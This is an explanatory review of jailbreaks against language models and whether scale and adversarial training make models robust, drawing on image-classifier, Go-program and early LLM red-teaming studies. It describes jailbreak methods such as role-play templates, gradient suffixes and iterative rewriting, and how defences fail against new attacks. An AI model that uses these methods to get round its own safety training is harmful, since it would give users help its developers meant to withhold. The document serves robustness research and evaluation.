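# Model scale and adversarial training as remedies for jailbreaks: what was expected, what was measured and what it cost

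## What jailbreaks are, how adversarial training works and how robustness is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers train the models behind chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as for help building weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Users began posting jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

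Two remedies for jailbreaks have seemed natural from the start. One is to make models larger, on the reasoning that a more capable model should recognize a disguised request. The other is adversarial training, in which a developer repeatedly attacks a model and trains it to behave correctly on the attacks found.

### How a model comes to refuse

In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the model gets better at predicting the next word across an enormous quantity of text. That objective doesn't train the model to refuse anything. A model fresh from pretraining also follows instructions poorly and reproduces the bias and abuse in its data (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023, *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*).

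Developers therefore train the model further. Instruction tuning uses examples that pair an instruction with a good response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

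A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it was set up to refuse. For example, a bakery's chatbot configured never to reveal a shortbread recipe might refuse a direct request, but give the full recipe when a customer asks for a short play in which a retired baker teaches a grandchild to make the shortbread. Researchers call a jailbreak universal if it works on most harmful requests in a domain. Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task.

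*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions as well as for obeying harmful ones, and an attacker can phrase a harmful request so that the model favours helpfulness over safety. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a far wider range of inputs than safety training, so the model can competently handle some inputs that safety training never covered. According to *Speak Out of Turn* (2024), long conversations were once such a gap because safety training data contained few of them.

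More adversarial training could fill the gaps in coverage, although more pretraining might open new ones. The conflict between helpfulness and refusal is harder to train away, because pushing a model towards refusal risks over-refusal, in which it blocks harmless requests.

### Attackers and their methods

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can use them to calculate how a small change in the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the replies.

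Four classes of attack are common. A template attack wraps the request in a fixed disguise, such as a role-play or an encoding. A gradient-based suffix attack uses the model's gradients to choose text to append to the request; the standard example is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), from 2023. In a rewriting attack, a second language model repeatedly rephrases the request based on the target model's replies. In a conversational attack, a person works towards the forbidden answer over several turns.

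Keeping a model's weights secret only partly blocks white-box attacks. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) optimised suffixes on an open model with half a billion parameters (weights) and tried them on a different model with eight billion, which they treated as closed. The suffixes worked on 15% of requests, and success then levelled off even when more compute went into the search.

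### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard mathematical form comes from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave a formula equivalent to

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as a photograph, $y$ is its correct label, and $f_{\theta}$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, chosen from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, such as all those that shift no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output on the altered input moves further from $y$. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause with an allowed change. $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst-case loss over the data, and the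 outer minimum represents the developer's search for weights that keep the average low.

For a chat model, $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is a refusal, and $x+\delta$, which no longer means numerical addition, is the request after the attacker has reworded it or added to it.

In each round of adversarial training, the developer freezes the model's weights and runs an attack on each input in a batch. For images, Mądry and colleagues started from a random allowed point, took a small step in a direction that raised the loss, moved the result back into $\mathcal{S}$ if it had left, and repeated. For text, the developer can use a suffix search or a rewriting model. The developer then holds the attacked inputs fixed and updates the weights to make the correct output more likely on them. For a chat model, the batch should also contain harmless requests with helpful answers, because otherwise the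 model can reduce its loss by refusing everything. The developer has to generate new attacks for the next round because the old ones targeted the previous weights.

If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the model. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, and it assumes that the attack used in training found something near the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues had decent evidence for this assumption on images. For individual images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points and kept reaching much the same peak loss, though they could not exclude a rare, isolated point with a higher loss.

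Adversarial training is harder with language for two reasons. Nobody has written down a set $\mathcal{S}$ that contains every persona, language and conversation an attacker might try, and text changes in whole words, which makes gradient search awkward. Latent adversarial training avoids the second difficulty by altering a model's internal activations or input embeddings instead of its text. Even so, almost all developers of leading models use adversarial training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and attackers still succeed at a high rate.

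### Three quantities called scale

"Scale" as a remedy for jailbreaks can mean any of three things. The first is model size and pretraining compute, which tend to grow together and are what most people mean by a bigger model. The second is adversarial-training compute, which developers use to find attacks and train the model on them. It can grow while the model stays the same size. The third is inference-time compute, which a finished model uses to reason before it answers. Developers can increase it without retraining the model.

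Researchers count all three in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Ehghaghi and colleagues use the approximation that a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ FLOPs to process $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words), and about $4NL$ more to work backwards through the model and compute gradients. An ordinary training step thus takes about $6NL$ FLOPs. If the attack in each round takes ten gradient steps, the round needs about eleven times as many FLOPs as ordinary training on the same data.

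The compute needed for each white-box attack step also scales with model size $N$. Doubling the size doubles the compute per step, even if the model is no harder to fool, so a larger model that takes more FLOPs to break is not necessarily better at resisting attacks.

### Why a success rate needs a budget

The attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests on which an attack works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because most studies count a request as broken if any attempt at it succeeds, instead of counting individual attacks. The rate then depends on the attack budget, which is the number of attempts and the compute, money or expert hours the attacker may use.

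Let each attempt succeed with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

| Attempts | Each succeeds 1% of the time | Each succeeds 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |

If a jailbreak has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt, the chance that it works at least once is 63% over 100 attempts and nearly 100% over 1,000. If a defence cuts the per-attempt chance tenfold, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same result. That hinders a person typing prompts by hand much more than someone running a script.

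Published comparisons have not always given each attack the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one in which an attack based on repeated sampling appeared to beat GCG by 89% to 31% on a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The GCG figure was based on one response per request and the other on the best of 392. They also sent Llama 2 160 plain requests with no jailbreak, took 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting, and got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, with a somewhat different judge. Many of the 160 requests were barely harmful, which raises both success rates.

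Changing the number of calls an attack may make to the target model can reverse the ranking of attacks. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks at different numbers of calls, including TAP, which rewrites the request, and Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to the request and tries again. At five calls, TAP had a success rate of 60.5% and Best-of-N 43.5%, but at a hundred calls Best-of-N was ahead, 96.0% to 91.5%.

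Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to measure an attack's effort in FLOPs rather than calls, by analogy with the "work factor" of classical security, the effort it takes to break a system. On a model without safety training, their template, rewriting and GCG attacks all succeeded on every request within ten steps, but GCG needed over six times as much compute as the templates to succeed on half of them, because each GCG step tests 128 candidate suffixes. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute measures how long his team takes to break a system, which he called a "pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). Success rates mean little without the number of attempts, which an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) included when it put sophisticated attackers at about a 50% success rate given ten attempts.

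### Where the simple formula fails

Real attempts are not independent draws with one shared probability, partly because success rates differ between requests. If attempts succeed 2% of the time for one request and never for another, the average success rate is 1%, but a thousand attempts at each will succeed only for the first.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data on 159 harmful requests. Each request on its own followed the formula, but for most of the models the average success rate across requests rose much more slowly, because a few requests had only a tiny chance of succeeding on each attempt. They described the slower rise as a power law, though *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the fit is clean.

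Repeated attempts may not be independent. In one experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), the attack sent the same string every time to a model with its randomness switched off, so a hundred attempts amounted to little more than one. Dependence can also help the attacker, because a person or a model rewriting the prompts learns from each refusal. He et al. note that companies limit query rates and suspend accounts, so an attacker may not get to make a thousand attempts.

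When there are thousands of responses per request, a program usually decides which ones count as successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one translation-based attack at 96.0% with a check that only looked for refusal phrases, and at 2.7% with a language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of their three target models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English.

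Errors like these distort comparisons in a predictable way. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. In their example, two systems both break 50% of the time and the judge is right about 80% of responses from each, but it errs in different directions, so one system scores 46% and the other 60%.

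*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) tested four common judges against 6,642 human labels and found them little better than chance. The sample was hard to judge because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals. For the same reason, the audit could not show how many successes that judge had missed. False alarms are still a serious problem for measuring attacks that rely on repetition, because the formula for repeated attempts also applies to the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand will almost certainly flag at least one if it sees 10,000 of them, and Best-of-N can make that many attempts at a single request.

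Nguyen and colleagues measured the effects of repeated attempts and of a crude judge in one small test. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to a Llama 2 model that had refused all of them when asked once. After 100 tries at each request, the success rate was 100% by the phrase check, 50% by the language-model judge and about 42% by a person's informal reading. Repetition alone got the model to comply with a good share of the requests, and the phrase check gave a success rate more than twice as high as the person's reading.

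### What a remedy might claim

The most modest claim is that a remedy lowers the attack success rate at a fixed budget. To test it, evaluators need to use the same requests, budget and judge before and after the remedy is applied. They also need an adaptive attack, one designed or optimised against the particular defence, though they often skip this. Old attacks failing against a new defence is weak evidence, since the developer may have trained on them.

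A stronger claim is that the remedy increases the attacker's effort faster than the defender's. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim for this kind of deterrence and give up on perfect robustness. *TRACE* (2026) measures the attacker's effort by dividing the average budget per request by the success rate. An attack that uses 20 queries per request and works 40% of the time therefore needs 50 queries per success. If the undefended model took only five, the defence has increased the attacker's effort tenfold. Whether that is a good result depends on the defender's effort, which the ratio leaves out. To include it, one can plot the attack compute needed for a fixed success rate against defence compute, with both axes logarithmic. A slope above 1 means that each time the defender doubles its compute, the attacker must more than double theirs, while a slope below 1 means that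 the attacker can keep up with a smaller proportional increase.

The strongest claim is that the remedy stops every attack, whatever the attacker's budget. A single successful attack refutes this claim, but failed attacks can't fully prove it. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts in a row will still all fail about 5% of the time. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that some systems resisted the jailbreak families it tested, but this result doesn't extend to other families.

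A model can become harder to break and still be breakable. By late 2025, the time Davies and his team needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, but they still broke every system they tested. An attacker with a full working day would have broken both the earlier and the later models, while one with an hour would have broken only the earlier ones.

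## Where the expectation came from: image classifiers and Go programs

Researchers had tried both remedies on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into fixed classes, years before they were needed for chatbots. A classifier can be nearly perfect on ordinary pictures and still fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to cause a mistake. Mądry and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and it got 99.2% of the test images right. After a single calculated change to the pixels of each image, it got 6.4% right.

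After adversarial training, the digit network still classified 89.3% of test images correctly under the strongest attack in the study, a measure called robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, robust accuracy reached only 45.8%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 87.3%, against 95.2% with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues thought the CIFAR-10 result "far from satisfactory", but they expected larger networks to improve it and concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach".

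### Why robustness needs larger networks and more data

Mądry and colleagues gave a geometric argument for larger networks. Each training image can be treated as a point, and the allowed changes to it as a small box around that point. A classifier needs a boundary that separates the points of one class from those of another. To be robust, it must also keep that boundary out of every box, which can require a much more complicated shape. When they trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks assigned every image to the same class. The loss on attacked images fell as the researchers repeatedly doubled the network's size.

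Size helped far less without adversarial training. Larger networks with ordinary training resisted one-step attacks somewhat better, but according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the same experiments showed that their accuracy against a multi-step attack was zero at every size. The early evidence therefore supported combining the two remedies, but gave little reason to expect much from size alone.

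*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) tested the effect of network depth on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks on ordinary pictures by only 0.5 points. Robust accuracy was still improving at 638 layers. The attack was fairly difficult, because it had to make the network choose one particular wrong class, picked at random.

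Training only on attacked images cut the 152-layer network's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 78.9% to 62.3%, and even the 638-layer network trained this way reached only 68.7%. Xie and Yuille also showed that a weak test can make a defence look much stronger than it is. They rebuilt an earlier method that scored 38.1% against a ten-step attack. When they increased the attack to 2,000 steps, the score fell to 2.1%.

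The amount of training data also limited robustness. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified its training images almost perfectly even under attack. It classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. The network was large enough to fit the attacked training images, but its robustness did not generalize to new ones.

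To see why, they studied a toy problem with two classes. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, equal to a fixed unknown pattern $\theta$ for one class and $-\theta$ for the other, plus random noise. The entries of $\theta$ are about 1 in size and the noise in each is about $d^{1/4}$. A single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. If an attacker can shift every number by up to $\varepsilon$, the learner needs on the order of

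$$n \approx \varepsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}$$

examples, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

A simple classifier shows where the square root comes from. The learner flips the signs of the examples from the second class, averages all $n$ examples, and uses the result as a list of weights. The noise in each weight is about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. On an ordinary input the noise largely cancels out, and the true pattern contributes about $d$ to the classifier's score. But an attacker can push each of the $d$ numbers in whichever direction lowers the score, so the noise no longer cancels and the score drops by about $\varepsilon d \cdot d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. The true pattern outweighs this drop only once $n$ exceeds roughly $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning algorithm or type of model can do substantially better on this problem. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which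 has 3,072 colour values, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.

The penalty depends on the data, though. If every number in the original input is $+1$ or $-1$, a classifier can undo the attack by rounding each one to the nearer value, and one example is enough again. MNIST digits are almost entirely black or white, so the most impressive early result came from an unusually easy case. On a set of more than 600,000 house-number photographs, accuracy on ordinary pictures levelled off with significantly fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

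### The universal law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) supported the case for larger models with a theorem about a model's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. If the constant is low, a small change to a picture can't change the output much.

Suppose a model with $p$ parameters learns from $n$ examples, each a list of $d$ numbers, and the labels contain some noise. If it fits the examples more closely than the noise level, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

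$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor for how far the fit's error falls below the noise level. Fitting the data takes about $n$ parameters, and with that many the bound is $\sqrt{d}$, which is 28 for a digit image of 784 pixels. For a smooth fit, the bound has to come down to a constant, which requires $p$ of order $nd$, or about $d$ times as many parameters.

The proof starts from the fact that, for many distributions of high-dimensional inputs, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, a property related to isoperimetry. If the $n$ examples are given random labels of $+1$ and $-1$, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ that was chosen in advance would have to be near $+1$ on many points and near $-1$ on many others. The chance that it matches all the labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent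 roughly $e^{p}$ meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For a fair chance that at least one of them fits, $p$ has to be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges into the law.

Bubeck and Sellke then applied the law to real datasets, but warned that this part was highly speculative. Because pictures vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, Bubeck and Sellke replaced $d$ with a guess at this smaller number. For MNIST they estimated that a robust model needs one to ten million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. For ImageNet the estimate was 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had between 100 million and a billion. They raised the "tantalizing possibility" that the only reason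 robust ImageNet models did not exist was that nobody had trained a large enough network.

That possibility doesn't follow from the theorem, which shows only that a model with too few parameters can't fit the data smoothly. A model with enough parameters may still fit it badly. For idealised data, Bubeck and Sellke built a smooth function with $n(d+1)$ parameters by placing a small bump of the right height at each training point. It fits every training example but is zero away from them, so it is useless on new pictures. The theorem also doesn't imply that ordinary training would find a better function if one existed.

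Whether the extra parameters are necessary depends on the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) points out that the original law only allows for the possibility of a smooth fit, and argues that for general distributions on the order of $n$ parameters may be enough. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extended the theorem from squared error to a broad family of loss functions, but their result is also a lower bound.

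### Measuring what more compute buys

By 2023 the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen to 71%, against attacks that could shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Many of the best models were very large ones from industrial laboratories. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how much longer compute could drive this progress. They trained 320 models, varying the network's size, the number of attack steps, the loss function and the use of synthetic images, and fitted a curve to the best model at each level of compute:

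$$\text{robust accuracy} \propto \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.023, so a model at 60% would gain about 1.4 percentage points. The electricity bill grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

This curve may underestimate how much robustness improves with compute. The best of the 320 models reached 60.14%, well short of the record, and when Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published score of 63.58%, they got 59.92%. Their compute range covered only two orders of magnitude. They also used at most a million synthetic images, though they found that models trained with synthetic data improved faster with compute than models trained without it.

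Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, pushed much further on data, using image generators to produce up to 100 million pictures for each of their scaling runs. They fitted a law with separate terms for the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training images $D$. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

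$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where $L$ is a loss that combines performance on ordinary and attacked images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the 0.48 stays. Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss into robust accuracy with a second fit, $1.2575 - 0.7496L$, which gives a ceiling of about 90%.

Approaching the ceiling takes a lot of compute. If a developer divides extra compute between $N$ and $D$ in the best way, the two exponents imply that ten times the compute removes only about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Training also took about $7822ND$ FLOPs, against the usual estimate of $6ND$ for a language model. Running ten attack steps per image made each training step use about nine times as much compute. Much of the remaining difference comes from the type of network, which reuses each weight at many positions in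 an image.

The law did help them allocate compute better. Their best model, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images (some of them repeats), set a record at the time with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% on ordinary pictures. They also found that making a network larger can reduce robustness when the compute budget is fixed. An earlier leading model had been too large for its budget, and a network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same compute, scored 71.59% robust accuracy against the larger model's 70.69%.

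Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is several hundred million times the compute behind their best model. Better algorithms could lower the figure, and extrapolating over so many orders of magnitude is unreliable, but the estimate makes adding compute alone look hopeless for a dataset of tiny pictures. Researchers were still working on the problem when *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) appeared.

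Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best model. Assuming that people would get all the other images right, their average accuracy on the full test was 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like a different class. Without those images, the model's score rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Three colleagues are a small sample, and the attack had targeted the network rather than people. Still, the study suggests that part of the limit on accuracy comes from the test itself, since changing every colour value by 8 is sometimes enough to make people mistake a picture of a horse for a dog.

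### Superhuman Go programs that lose to simple tricks

Go programs play the board game far better than any human, so they are a good test of one possible defense of scale, that image classifiers just weren't capable enough. The rules also limit an attacker to legal moves, and the programs learn by playing against themselves, which already resembles adversarial training.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They froze KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After training with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, the attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without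 search, that is, without looking ahead at possible moves. The researchers then added a hand-written rule to stop KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A new attacker trained against the patched program found a different weakness. This cyclic attack gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Training the attacker took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. With ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

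Human amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original attacker then won none of its 50 games against one of the retrained versions. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games using a slightly different ring when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

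*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence after more than twice as much adversarial training, and tested two other defences as well. The old cyclic attacker at first won 0% of its games against the defended KataGo. After further training against it, which took 8% of the compute used for the defence, the attacker won 92%. Another attacker learned a new trick that makes KataGo give away two stones needlessly.

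In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the new KataGo. With a modest amount of search, the final version beat every attacker it had trained against, but it did not beat new ones. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a design borrowed from image recognition, with a transformer, and cyclic attacks beat that too.

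| Version of KataGo | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | Cyclic | 97% | 4,096 | 14% |
| Trained on cyclic positions | Two-stone gift | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, newly trained | 81% | 512 | under 5% |

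A human player would find the successful rings much alike and about equally easy to defend against. KataGo apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues concluded that simple defences can't be relied on to make a program robust, even when its average play is superhuman.

The defences did make attacks harder. Wang and colleagues needed more compute for each gain in win rate against the retrained KataGo, and thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make exploiting it impractical. The Go results don't settle that question, because they give the attacker's compute as a share of the defender's at particular levels of defence, but not how that share changes as the defender uses more. An attacker that needs 5% of the defender's compute now might need much more or much less than 5% once the defender uses ten times as much.

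### What carries over to language

Image researchers agree on how much an attacker may change an image. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is a change of 8 in each colour value, so robust accuracy has a clear meaning and laboratories can compare scores. Jailbreaks have no agreed limit of this kind, so the image exponents and the 90% ceiling can't predict how often jailbreaks will succeed. A law about smooth changes to numerical inputs also has no direct equivalent for rewritten text.

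A jailbreak can change a request until the answer no longer helps with anything harmful, just as an attack on an image classifier can make a picture invalid by changing it until it no longer shows a horse. The translation attack, for example, mostly got the model to translate the request back into English. Counting such cases as successful attacks makes a model look less robust than it is.

Go is closer to a conversation than image classification is, since the attacker can make any legal move and works towards its goal over many turns. But Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, while a chat model has to help with a wide range of legitimate tasks, and someone has to judge whether its answer did harm. A chat model can also refuse, which a Go program can't usefully do.

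The lessons about method carry over to language models more easily than the numbers do. Research on both image classifiers and Go programs found that defences looked strong against old or weak attacks but much weaker once someone trained a new attack against the finished system. It also found that models could learn to resist the attacks they were trained on and still fail against similar ones. Experiments on language models are needed to show whether the poor returns on compute carry over too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which ran such experiments, applies the conclusion that scale alone is not a full solution only to computer vision.

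## The expectation reaches language models, 2022 to 2023

Developers expected each new generation of language models to be harder to break than the last. They also had the bolder expectation that jailbreaks would eventually end.

### What developers and researchers said in print

*Jailbroken* quotes three statements in which AI developers expressed the modest expectation without promising an end to jailbreaks. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. A month later Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described Claude v1.3 as "safer and less susceptible to adversarial attacks". Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that the company was "just getting started" but was encouraged by how well aligned its models already were.

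The bolder claim seems to have been rare in print. In language-model research, the project that came closest to it was at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and aimed for a system that never produced a forbidden kind of text. But in the project's paper, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wrote that adversarial training would push a model to avoid catastrophic failures provided that the attacks covered enough of the inputs that cause them.

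Researchers didn't generally expect size to help on its own. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) noted that Anthropic's earlier work had typically found that larger models produced more toxic text. They put most of their hope in reinforcement learning from human feedback, so they mainly tested size in combination with safety training.

### Anthropic's test at three sizes

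Ganguli and colleagues compared four kinds of chat model, each at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The plain model had one example conversation before the user's first message, and the prompted model had 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The third kind used rejection sampling, in which the prompted model generated 16 responses and the researchers kept the two that a reward model scored as least harmful. They made the fourth by training the prompted model with reinforcement learning to score highly on the same reward model.

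The attackers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get the model to say something harmful. Each attempt was a conversation, usually of one to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two responses and chose the more harmful one, and the researchers trained the reward model on these choices. Afterwards the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and the researchers recorded the worst score that the reward model gave to any reply in the conversation.

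By the reward model's scores, only the models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew. The other three kinds stayed about equally hard to attack at every size. The rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack overall, apparently because the method favoured evasive answers, but at 52 billion parameters the models trained with reinforcement learning were about as hard to attack.

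The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model. The improvement appeared in a score that reinforcement learning had trained the models to maximise, so a larger model might have become better at scoring well without becoming much harder to misuse. The human ratings were also noisy. When reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

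Three sizes would be a weak basis for a trend even with a perfect measure. Thousands of conversations can establish how one particular model behaves, but they can't show how much the result would change if Anthropic trained another model of the same size. Suppose size made no difference and scores varied at random between training runs. Three scores would still come out in rising order one time in six. With four kinds of model, the chance that at least one would show a steady rise is

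$$1-\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^4 \approx 52\%$$

if the kinds vary independently. This calculation ignores how large the rise was, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's trend was an accident. But three points also can't distinguish a steady improvement from one that levels off just past the largest model.

The researchers also matched each language model with a reward model of the same size, so the 52-billion-parameter model may have improved because its reward model was better. Comparisons of so few sizes are common. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) found that most reported trends in safety with scale rest on two to five sizes from a single model family.

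The crowdworkers also spent little time on each attack. They could finish at least ten conversations an hour, or about six minutes each, and some reused simple templates to work faster. Anthropic's own staff found role-play attacks that succeeded against the reinforcement-learning models but don't appear in the crowdworkers' data. The study is decent evidence that size plus safety training helped against a crowdworker's quick attempt, at least as the reward model judged it, but much weaker evidence that they helped against a patient attacker.

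### Redwood's attempt to build a filter that never failed

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood chose a narrower task and a much higher standard. They gave a story-writing model three sentences of fan fiction and had it propose a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters then estimated how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury to any character, and the system discarded sentences that scored too high.

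The researchers could make the filter very cautious. With a threshold of about 0.18%, the classifier rejected roughly a quarter of harmless passages, but the story model could generate another passage each time. When people compared filtered and unfiltered continuations, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and trained a new version after each. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier wrongly accepted. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The three rounds added about 19,000 training examples, and people labelled about a third of them as injurious.

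| Average time to find a failure | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time attackers needed, both with and without the tool, though the 44-minute figure for attackers without it is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. Attackers with the tool needed 26 minutes to break the trained classifier, only slightly longer than the 20 minutes attackers without it needed to break the original.

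The final classifier resisted most of the attacks that had worked on earlier versions, while attacks that worked on the final version usually worked on the earlier ones too. This suggests that adversarial training had fixed old weaknesses without creating many new ones. It made no measurable difference on ordinary passages, where the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries.

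Ziegler and colleagues thought many failures came from the small classifier's limited understanding, and a larger one would do substantially better. But they expected larger models to leave them in "qualitatively the same situation", since even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

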